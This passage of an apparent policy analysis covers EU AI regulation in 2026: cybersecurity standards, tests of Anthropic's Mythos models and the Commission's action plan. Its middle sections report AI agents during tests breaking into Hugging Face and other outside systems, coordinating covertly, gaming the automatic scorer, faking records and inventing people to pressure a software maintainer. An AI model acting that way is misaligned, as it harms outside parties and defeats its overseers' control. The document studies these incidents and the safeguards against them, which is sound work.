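Critics also worry that customers will read too much into a CE marking. The draft on AI cybersecurity describes measures for reaching appropriate resilience, but it offers no guarantee against every attack and leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards and rules. A hiring tool could pass every poisoning test in the draft while running on a server that nobody has updated for two years. Other laws may forbid that, but an employer who sees the marking is unlikely to know which rules the provider followed.

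The presumption of conformity makes a weak standard worse than ordinary bad advice. An authority that finds a flaw in the poisoning test must still prove that a particular tool falls short, even if the committee already knows about the flaw and plans to fix it in the next version. The Commission can prevent this by refusing to cite a poor standard, but it would be under pressure from its own deadline.

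Defenders of standards have three replies, and the evidence supports them to different degrees.

They argue that officials can check compliance with a standard more easily than with a broad legal duty. This is true of the 24-hour reporting rule and the medical tests. It is only partly true of AI security, because officials can check whether a provider carried out a poisoning test but cannot yet compare the result with an agreed score. Pouget and Zuhdi add that clear standards matter most to small companies, which suffered disproportionately from the vague wording of the EU's data protection law. A start-up with ten employees would rather have a numerical threshold than pay lawyers to decide what "appropriate" means, as a large developer can.

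They also argue that a committee can update a standard without reopening the law, and the cybersecurity draft is a good example. In 2024, *The risk of unreliable standards* criticized Article 15 for concentrating on training and overlooking attacks on systems already in use, such as model extraction, in which an outsider queries a model enough times to build a near copy of it. The draft now counts extraction as a confidentiality attack, and its definition of data poisoning includes false data that a system reads while in use. But the committee has needed more than three years to get this far, and attackers change their methods much faster.

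The last reply is that governments can *enforce* standards through existing market surveillance. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems who break their duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. The argument is sound for toys and lifts, where the authorities have decades of practice, but the Omnibus cites delays in setting up the national authorities for AI, so most of this enforcement is still only planned.

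The record to mid-2026 supports relying on standards for conventional security, but much less so for attacks specific to AI. The precautionary rules have a similar gap, since the Code lets each company set its own thresholds. The gap for data poisoning should be easier to close, because any competent laboratory can plant 500 fake records, repeat the experiment and get a comparable result. The committee mainly has to decide how much change to tolerate, whereas for loss of control, researchers would first have to agree on which experiment to run.

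## April to July 2026: a model that finds software flaws changes the priorities

On 7 April 2026, the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Over the next three months, cyber offence moved to the top of the EU's agenda on advanced AI.

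One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, which countless programs use to play video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine. The programs' maintainers had fixed all of these flaws by the announcement. For many other flaws that were still unfixed, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that lets outsiders check later that the company had the details in April.

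Anthropic attributed these abilities to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning. That makes them hard to remove, because the model can find the same flaw for a maintainer or a criminal. The company said it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try them on a less capable model. It gave Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It wanted them to fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool.

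Anthropic took a precaution in the ordinary sense when it held the model back before anybody had used it to cause harm. No EU rule required this. The company had a commercial interest in presenting its model as exceptionally powerful, so independent tests were important.

### What the British tests measured

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested the model that month. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

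The other kind is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish. The institute's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial control systems. But it got stuck in the ordinary IT part, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

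In May the institute tested a newer version. It completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10, according to results quoted by Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

Ten attempts is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 runs from about 7% to 65%, and for 6 in 10 from about 26% to 88%. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large could appear by chance in about a quarter of such comparisons. The first success on "Cooling Tower" is better evidence that the newer version had improved.

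The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. At the price Anthropic set for its partners once their free credits ran out, that would cost $2,500 if the model only read text and $12,500 if it only wrote it. If 3 in 10 attempts succeeded and every attempt used the full allowance, one takeover would cost between about $8,300 and $41,700. An expert charging $200 an hour would charge $4,000 for the same 20 hours of work. At these prices, the model's main advantage to an attacker would be that someone with enough money could run hundreds of copies at once but would struggle to hire hundreds of experts.

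The institute also tracks the length of tasks that models can complete without help, measured by the time a person would need. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which raises the growth over a year from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

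Even the slower rate is a problem for anyone who relies on harmonised standards. The Commission asked for the AI cybersecurity standard 44 months before its planned publication. If the slower rate held for that long, the tasks would grow about 45-fold.

### What a simulated network leaves out

The institute had told the model to attack and given it access to the network. The test networks had no staff watching for intruders and none of the usual defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

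Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model takes over an unmonitored network in 60% of attempts. The owner then installs monitoring that has a 5% chance of detecting and stopping the attack at each step. The chance of getting through all 32 steps undetected is 0.95^32, or about 19%, so the model succeeds in about 12% of attempts. If the chance of detection is 10% per step, the success rate falls to about 2%. Real steps are not equally visible, and a skilled attacker would avoid the ones that are easiest to detect, but even mediocre monitoring helps against a long attack.

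*When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a paper from the think tank Carnegie Europe, says the institute found that the model struggled against a hardened, actively defended environment. The institute's April post reports no such test. Neither range had active defenders, and the institute planned to build defended ones later.

### Parliament asks for a plan, and for access

On 4 May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen. According to InfoCom's *Ευρωβουλευτές ζητούν ευρωπαϊκό σχέδιο απέναντι σε AI hacking κινδύνους* (2026), a Greek account based on Politico's reporting, they called the EU's rules inadequate for tools like Mythos. They asked for a European plan to reduce the risks, better rules for disclosing and fixing software flaws, and priority protection for operators in critical sectors. They also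 wanted ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to have access to Mythos and similar models. One signatory, the Dutch liberal Bart Groothuis, complained that Europe was "not at the table".

Parliament's internal market committee held a hearing on 6 May. Anthropic declined to attend, saying the invitation had come too late. Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* reports that a senior Commission official, Despina Spanou, described the existing cybersecurity framework as "designed to be future-proof" and said the task now was to implement it properly. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, said that from 2 August the Commission would be able to demand information from developers and access to their models. NL Times reports that members disputed the Commission's claim that existing rules could protect organisations.

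The full Parliament debated the subject on 19 May. The centre-right, social democratic, liberal and Left groups called for a dedicated European strategy, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*. Much of the debate was about dependence on American companies. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, wanted "equivalent firepower" to Mythos, and Markéta Gregorová of the Greens wanted access to it "at any cost". Others asked for more work on defence. Jaroslava Pokorná Jermanová, from the right-wing Patriots for Europe group, wanted to spend the money on protecting infrastructure, testing its security and holding practical exercises. None of the speakers Agence Europe quotes mentioned extinction or loss of control.

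Virkkunen replied that existing law provided the necessary tools but that governments and companies now had to implement it fully. She was largely right about the law, but the Commission could not use its new powers over advanced models until nearly four months after Anthropic's announcement. A new law would have taken much longer, since Parliament and the Council had taken more than three years to adopt the AI Act.

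The dispute over access eased in June, when Anthropic extended its programme to 150 more organisations in fifteen countries, as Csernatoni and Pawlak report. It worsened again when the US government ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to its newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees and in effect disabled the models for every customer. On 7 July, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* that Washington had lifted the controls. By then ENISA and other European authorities had been given restricted access to Mythos through Anthropic's programme, after intense lobbying by Brussels. European defenders had learned that either a company or a foreign government could cut off their access.

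### The Commission's plan of 7 July

Virkkunen presented a plan with nine measures to Parliament on 7 July. The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* notes that she proposed no new legislation, so the plan itself has no legal force. The measures and dates come from the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026):

| Measure | Planned date |
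|---|---|
| A European capacity to evaluate AI models, which must cover cybersecurity | 2027 |
| A blueprint for giving European organisations access to models with advanced cyber abilities | End of 2026 |
| A secure platform for testing AI as a defensive tool | End of 2026 |
| Guidance from ENISA on AI-powered attacks and on using AI safely in defence | From summer 2026 |
| Better procedures and databases for handling software flaws | From summer 2026 |
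| A pilot campaign to repair critical open-source software | End of 2026 |
| A competition to build AI that helps security teams fix flaws | End of 2026 |
| Computing power for testing, training and running defensive AI in Europe | No date |
| Training for cybersecurity staff in using AI | End of 2026 |

Only the evaluation capacity is meant for assessing how dangerous a model is. The Commission wants it because most organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. Its evaluators would advise on compliance but could not certify a model. A hospital or a power company could use the testing platform to see how well an AI tool finds flaws in a simulated copy of its systems, but it would have to arrange its own access to the model and pay its own costs.

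The access blueprint will set out criteria for deciding which authorities, infrastructure operators, security firms and researchers should get access to a restricted model, and what to do if a company or foreign government withdraws that access. But it will not require any developer to give Europeans access. Bertuzzi describes the plan as mostly recommendations and cites critics who see it as a patchwork of existing tools. That criticism is fair for the blueprint, since the US government could block access again whatever the criteria are.

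The repair measures are more promising. The Commission believes that AI now finds flaws faster than it helps people fix them, which gives attackers an advantage. In the open-source campaign, governments and companies would sponsor projects that critical infrastructure depends on and lend the maintainers skilled people or AI tools. Many such projects rely on a few volunteers, and a model like Mythos could easily produce more reports than they can handle.

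The 30 members of parliament got much of what they had asked for, including a plan and some access for ENISA, but no new law. The Commission asked member states to update their policies on disclosing flaws and to put NIS2 into effect "as a matter of urgency".

### Is cyber harm nearer and easier to treat?

Supporters of putting cybersecurity first got much of their best evidence in these months. AI-assisted attacks were already happening. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe a campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which attackers it believed worked for the Chinese state used its Claude model against foreign governments and critical infrastructure. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work without human guidance. Arghire (2026) reports in *European Commission Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupted Services* that, a year later, an AI-assisted attack disrupted some of the Commission's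 own services.

Testers could also measure the danger, within the limits already described, and engineers could reduce it. After Mythos Preview found the flaw in OpenBSD, the maintainers fixed it, whereas there is no comparable fix for loss of control. But a software fix protects only the organisations that install it, and the Commission considers installing fixes harder than producing them.

This leads to the more specific argument that basic network defence matters more than inspecting models. At the May hearing, Groothuis said most of the risk came from old software and wanted companies to get rid of it, because "That's where hackers live". After its tests, the AI Security Institute gave similar advice, telling organisations to install updates, control access, configure their systems securely and keep logs. These steps help against any attacker, whichever model they use and whether or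 not its developer obeys EU law.

They do have gaps. ENISA (2026) reports that the organisations it consulted expect attackers to have working exploits before a fix exists, so even a company that installs every update immediately would be exposed for a time. The organisations also expect AI to make the problems of old systems worse. For example, a hospital with a scanner whose manufacturer no longer updates its software can isolate the scanner from the rest of the network or replace it, but both cost money.

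Inspection is also more valuable than the argument implies. The institute's advice was credible because the institute had inspected the model. Without such tests, a hospital would have had only Anthropic's word that it needed to hurry. Inspection also costs little compared with securing a continent's networks. Most spending should therefore go to defence, but that is not a reason to stop testing models.

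### Do AI safety rules keep defensive tools out of Europe?

In *MEPs and Finance Ministers Sound Alarm on Cybersecurity Defense*, Jebelli argued that EU AI safety policy was delaying Europeans' access to the best defensive tools and leaving them more vulnerable. He is a computer engineer and competition lawyer who says in his profile that he has clients in the technology industry, which would benefit from lighter rules. He claimed that uncertainty about complying with the AI Act had discouraged companies from launching services in Europe even before the Act's most relevant provisions were in force. He also blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms.

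Mythos Preview is a poor example of this. Anthropic withheld it from the general public everywhere, including the United States, citing the risk of misuse. An American order caused the later interruption. European organisations did miss the first round of access, when all eleven named partners were American, but Anthropic did not blame EU law for its choice of partners.

The argument is more convincing about developers' willingness to cooperate with regulators. According to Bertuzzi, OpenAI and Anthropic had preferred that the AI Security Institute evaluate their models because it has no regulatory power. A developer may reasonably hesitate to show a dangerous result to an authority that can fine the company. The EU could reduce this reluctance by separating evaluators from enforcement staff, but its planned evaluation capacity will support the AI Office's regulatory work.

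### Models that anybody can download

Restricting access works only while few developers have such a model. In May, Groothuis predicted that Chinese models that anyone can download would follow within months, according to Aziz-Rohlje (2026) in *EU must act on unprecedented Mythos threat*, written for the liberal group. Leïla Chaibi of The Left estimated six to twelve months and doubted that EU rules could deal with such models. The Commission also expects the most advanced abilities to become more widely available, including to criminals.

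Article 55 of the AI Act applies to any general-purpose model with systemic risk on the EU market, even if its developer gives it away, so critics are wrong to conclude that these models escape the Act's duties on providers. In practice, though, much of the protection ends once the weights are public, because users can remove the model's refusals and the developer can neither see who is using it nor take back the copies. A developer in China with no business in Europe may also ignore a fine. The Commission could order the model off the European market, but criminals who had already downloaded it would still have it.

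This is therefore a strong argument for better network defence, but developers' duties still serve a purpose. Evaluating a model before publishing its weights is the last chance to discover that it is too dangerous to release, and some developers that publish weights, such as Mistral, have promised to evaluate theirs. Delay also helps, because if a downloadable equivalent arrives a year after Mythos Preview, defenders have a year to repair the flaws it can find.

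### Where the duty to test such a model comes from

The simplest version of the cybersecurity-first view would keep the security requirements and cut back the vaguer rules on systemic risk. The EU would then lose its only requirement that developers evaluate models such as Mythos Preview for cyber offence, which is in Article 55, the systemic-risk rule. Article 15 protects high-risk systems from tampering but does not require testing whether a model can break into somebody else's system. NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act place duties on possible victims and on the manufacturers of the products they use.

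The Commission's plan relies on the same rule. From August 2026, the Commission could request access to a model with systemic risk, require its developer to reduce the danger, impose a fine, or have the model withdrawn. Weakening the systemic-risk rules would therefore also weaken EU oversight of the danger that people who would put cybersecurity first consider most urgent.

That oversight already has a gap. The European Commission says in its press release *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that developers must evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market, but Bertuzzi reports that technology companies dispute whether the rules apply before launch. A developer that never offers its model in Europe may have no duties there, even though someone elsewhere could use the model to attack a Spanish hospital.

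A supporter of the cybersecurity-first view could accept all this and propose narrowing the systemic-risk rules to cyber offence. Legislators would have to amend the Act itself, because Article 55 covers every systemic risk and rewriting the Code of Practice would not change that. Narrower rules would let the AI Office concentrate its few specialists on a danger they can test for, and would free companies from writing scenarios for harms that nobody has observed.

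The savings would probably be modest, though, because testing for cyber offence alone still requires access to the model, independent evaluators, secure weights and incident reports. The EU would also give up its duty to examine models for other serious dangers. The Commission mentions biology, where general-purpose models also have growing abilities that people could misuse. Mythos Preview's cyber skills came from general progress in coding and reasoning, which could also produce a dangerous ability in a field that the narrower law left out.

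Cyber offence would also be hard to separate from loss of control. A model that can work through 32 steps of an attack alone has many of the skills it would need to break out of its own developer's network. A cyber evaluation would reveal those skills. But the AI Security Institute had instructed Mythos Preview to attack, and the narrower rule would not require any developer to find out whether its model might attack without being told to. That question was no longer hypothetical by the end of July, because AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests.

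## July to September 2026: AI agents break into outside systems during tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. A week after OpenAI's announcement, British government testers caught agents trying to deceive real people. Nobody had told the agents to target these outsiders.

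### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off the filters that block dangerous requests in its products, because they would have hidden what the models could do, and relied on an isolated environment to contain the agents. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, 198 of the tasks have never been solved by any model, and many agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat.

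OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to leave each other messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

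Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI describes the attack as a search for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues think most of the agents were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and that only about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' work.

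The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One continued anyway because the task seemed impossible and other agents were doing the same ("peers doing it"). Another refused to take part, and a third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. The investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of those agents did.

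Most of the agents stopped early on 12 July, probably because an unrelated process shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the attack, and linked the activity to the attack the next day.

The independent investigation had limits. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They took no payment and saw about 1,300 transcripts, but they had only six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model. OpenAI agreed the questions with them and could remove non-public information from their report. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the material, and they warn that it may have made mistakes or misled them.

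### Anthropic's search and the British tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which led to break-ins. In each, the model had to attack a fictional target and was told that it had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that runs tests for it, had left the connection open.

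The three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs, continuing each time after it recognised that the system was real, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before the registry removed it. It had considered whether it was on the real internet and wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model broke into one company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic suggests that newer models may behave better, though it accepts that three incidents under different conditions cannot show this.

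The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British body that had tested Mythos Preview in April, found more deliberate deception. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert and has found no resulting harm.

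Mythos 5 took seventeen of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so these figures cannot be treated as rates of misbehaviour. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

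### Were these ordinary security failures?

The incidents can be read as security failures, in which people left gaps that competent engineers know how to close. Anthropic and its contractor did not check whether the test machines could reach the internet. AISI allowed internet access on purpose but had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. Anthropic calls its own incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.

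Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also missed several warnings. In May, its agents began leaving each other messages. On 27 June, staff traced unusual network activity to an ExploitGym test, but the people on call decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and restarted the tests two days later.

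The behaviour can also seem less sinister. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior", a term that suggests granting a wish in a way the wisher never meant. Engineers can restrict an agent's access without a theory of its goals.

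The familiar remedies are to isolate each agent, give it few privileges, watch it and have somebody ready to stop it. But these controls would have to withstand more than ordinary ones do. OpenAI had isolated its agents from the internet, and they got out through previously unknown flaws. It now recommends several independent controls for each purpose, so that a single flaw is not enough to defeat them.

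A calculation with invented numbers shows why adding independent controls helps and why it may still fall short. Suppose each control has a 5% chance of failing against any one agent. With one control and 1,200 agents, at least one agent is almost certain to get through. With three independent controls, that chance falls to about 14%, and with four it is below 1%. The calculation assumes that each agent tries once and learns nothing from the others. The agents at OpenAI tried for days and shared what they found, so the real chances of one getting through would be higher.

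### Or early loss of control?

The loss-of-control reading is based on how the agents used the gaps. Mythos 5 could reach a software maintainer because it had an open internet connection, but that doesn't explain why it invented people to deceive one. AISI says that it never instructed the agent to deceive anybody and that the deception emerged as the agent pursued its task. Some of AISI's instructions wrongly implied that no legitimate solution existed, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed.

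The best evidence for this reading is in OpenAI's report, which traces the behaviour to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and was rewarded, which made similar behaviour more likely later. OpenAI found that unauthorised probing of this kind increased during one of the training runs behind the research model. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment (making models act as their developers intend) as of security. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

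The developers had given the systems their final aim, which was to pass a test, but nobody had authorised intermediate aims such as fooling the scorer or getting into Hugging Face. Anthropic says it saw no model pursue a goal of its own. Some of OpenAI's agents departed a little further from their assigned aim, risking failure on their own tasks to gather information for the group. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an approved tool, and thinks this habit carried over.

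OpenAI partly lost control for a time. Its agents ignored the limits of their task for days without anyone at the company knowing, but staff could still shut them down once they understood what was happening. The security reading fits the Anthropic case better, because the models mostly acted on a false belief that Anthropic had given them. Opus 4.7 was an exception, since it continued after recognising that its target was real. The British case is the clearest evidence about the model's behaviour, because AISI had left the internet open and the agent had no need to escape. However, AISI does not know when the agent understood that the people were real.

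Perfect isolation might have been enough to protect Hugging Face in July, because it would have contained even a badly behaved model. Better model behaviour might also have been enough, since a well-behaved model would have left Hugging Face alone even with an open connection. Neither remedy is available today, so there is good reason to want both.

### The attack under the Code of Practice

The Hugging Face attack best fits loss of control, one of the four risks that the Code requires companies to assess. It also resembled cyber offence because it was sophisticated, but no person wanted it to happen. The agents' hacking skills determined how much damage they could do, and OpenAI's weak direction and supervision let them attack Hugging Face. A company that assessed only cyber offence would have measured those skills, as OpenAI was doing when the agents escaped.

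It is less clear that the AI Act's duties covered the OpenAI research model mainly responsible for the break-ins. OpenAI never meant to sell it, so the Act's exclusion for models still in research or development may apply. But Article 55 mentions risks from development, so a lawyer could argue either way. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, but it powered only about one in twenty of the agents.

Both camps could name safeguards that might have helped:

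| Purpose | Security safeguards | Safeguards against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Separate the agents fully and remove shared credentials | Stop rewarding unauthorised shortcuts in training, and remove impossible tasks |
| Detect | Watch network traffic and follow up the alerts of June and July | Monitor the agents' written reasoning for plans to cheat or break in |
| Limit | Revoke exposed credentials and be able to stop a whole test at once | Suspend a model after unsanctioned behaviour until somebody has found the cause |

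OpenAI says the reasoning monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI was responsible for the breach and made this claim in hindsight, and outsiders have not checked it. Reasoning monitoring also works only while models write down what they intend. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents did not seem to be trying to disguise their reasoning. But about 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of what an agent had done, all of which appeared to be small experiments aimed at fooling the automatic scorer rather than people.

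OpenAI also reports that the instructions and software it uses in its products can make a model more than a hundred times less likely to attack outside systems during this test. That is a large improvement for little effort. Still, a hundredfold reduction from 700 attackers would leave seven, and a single agent found the credentials that let the others begin their attacks.

The safeguard in the bottom right of the table would probably have mattered most. If OpenAI had kept the research model suspended after 5 July until it understood why agents were seizing control of an internal service, the attack would not have happened that week. A security team could have ordered the suspension as easily as a safety team, but it would have had to investigate the model as well as the software flaw.

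### From a break-in to an irreversible loss of control

The July attack was a long way from an existential catastrophe. To cause one, agents would need a goal that persisted after their task ended. They would have to run on computers their developer could not switch off, which means copying the model's weights and paying for or stealing computing power. They would also have to survive a determined effort to remove them, and gain enough power over the economy, infrastructure or weapons that humanity could not recover.

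The incidents provide some evidence on each of these steps:

- **A lasting aim.** OpenAI's agents passed on what they had learned as their own runs ended, but the group was still trying to pass a test.
- **Independence.** Anthropic says none of its models copied itself out. Mythos 5 could not even obtain the money for a phone number. OpenAI's agents used other people's online accounts to store files and relay traffic, while the models themselves stayed on machines that OpenAI could turn off.
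- **Survival.** When Hugging Face revoked their access, one agent waited for the service to recover and another told the rest that a credential no longer worked. But on 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's systems. Ending the first group had not ended the intrusion.
- **Irreversible power.** The agents obtained data, code and credentials, all of which the victims could replace or protect again. Nothing in the incidents came close to this step.

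In February, Bengio and colleagues judged in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for such a scenario but were improving in relevant ones, including working without supervision. They also reported that experts disagreed widely about how likely the scenario was. The summer's incidents are further evidence of improvement, especially in cooperation among agents, but they do not show that systems now have the abilities it would require.

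Some computer scientists doubt that the remaining steps would follow. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the best defences against a misaligned system are measures outside the model, such as monitoring and limited privileges. They also expect that organisations will not trust a system with important work if it has been unreliable in smaller tasks. The incidents support the first argument, since ordinary precautions stopped the attack on the open-source project. But OpenAI restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over one of its services, which counts against the second. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence at all. If he is right, the last steps would need a different kind of system, though agents well short of that level have already done damage.

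How much the incidents should change anyone's mind depends on how surprising they were. Suppose someone put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and thought break-ins like these were certain to happen first if one was coming. If the break-ins were also 50% likely when no catastrophe was coming, that estimate should rise only to about 2%. If they were 10% likely in that case, it should rise to about 9%. A sceptic can say that anyone who gives thousands of hacking agents impossible tasks and weak supervision should expect break-ins. A supporter of precaution can reply that few people predicted that 700 of the agents would work together.

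The legal position has changed more clearly. In 2023 the EU would have lacked the kind of observed evidence it had in the antibiotics cases. Regulators can now point to documented cases of agents knowingly exceeding their limits, cooperating without permission and deceiving people. This evidence would help the EU defend a duty to monitor agents during tests, or to suspend a model after an incident. A ban on developing more capable models to prevent extinction would still depend on the steps nobody has observed.

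Investigators could gather better evidence with more access. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for its causes. Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model, and the scope they agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

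### Von der Leyen and the calls to slow down

Ursula von der Leyen cited the incidents in her State of the Union address on 16 September. In 2023 she had quoted a sentence about extinction, but this time she began with hacking. She told Parliament that adversaries would soon have models able to hack "on a level we never thought possible", according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). She then warned about models that help build more capable versions of themselves, and described agents that had escaped their test environments or inserted malicious code as an early sign of worse to come.

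The incidents support her first warning better than her second. They show that models can find unknown flaws and attack a real company, but none of the agents built a better version of itself. They are relevant to self-improvement only indirectly, because a developer that cannot supervise its agents during a test would have reason to worry about letting them design their successors.

She also cited the heads of the most advanced AI companies, who she said had told the EU it was time "to pace the frontier". She did not name them, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days earlier. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and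 Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same.

Kayser-Bril had complained that no executive who signed the 2023 letter went on to pause. That record improved slightly when OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, though OpenAI acted after an attack on another company. Neither executive's promise about evaluators obliges his company to slow down, but outside evaluators would make it easier to tell whether a company was keeping to a slower pace.

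The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists a meeting with the main AI developers to discuss how Europe can support their efforts, and further work with partner countries on evaluation, verification and early warning. Von der Leyen announced no new law. Public support could matter because EU competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit technical development. Companies that wanted to slow down together would need to show that their agreement qualified for an exemption, or ask legislators to limit the pace of development by law.

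## August to December 2026: the Commission begins to enforce the rules

On 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The rules had applied for a year, but the Commission had only been able to ask developers to cooperate. By early December it had questioned more than 30 companies and was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. Lawyers still disagreed about whether the Act covers a model that its developer has never sold.

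### The new powers

The Commission can now demand documents from a developer and, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, interview its employees. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators ask for the model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, with as much access as the developer's own staff have. By contrast, the outside investigators who visited OpenAI in August could not run the main model. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record the tests, which makes it harder for the developer to learn the questions and train the model to pass.

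The next step is to order changes. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk, but only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can also order developers to comply with the duties on documentation, copyright and legal representatives, but the article does not mention Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. So the Commission usually has to test a model before it can order the developer to make it safer.

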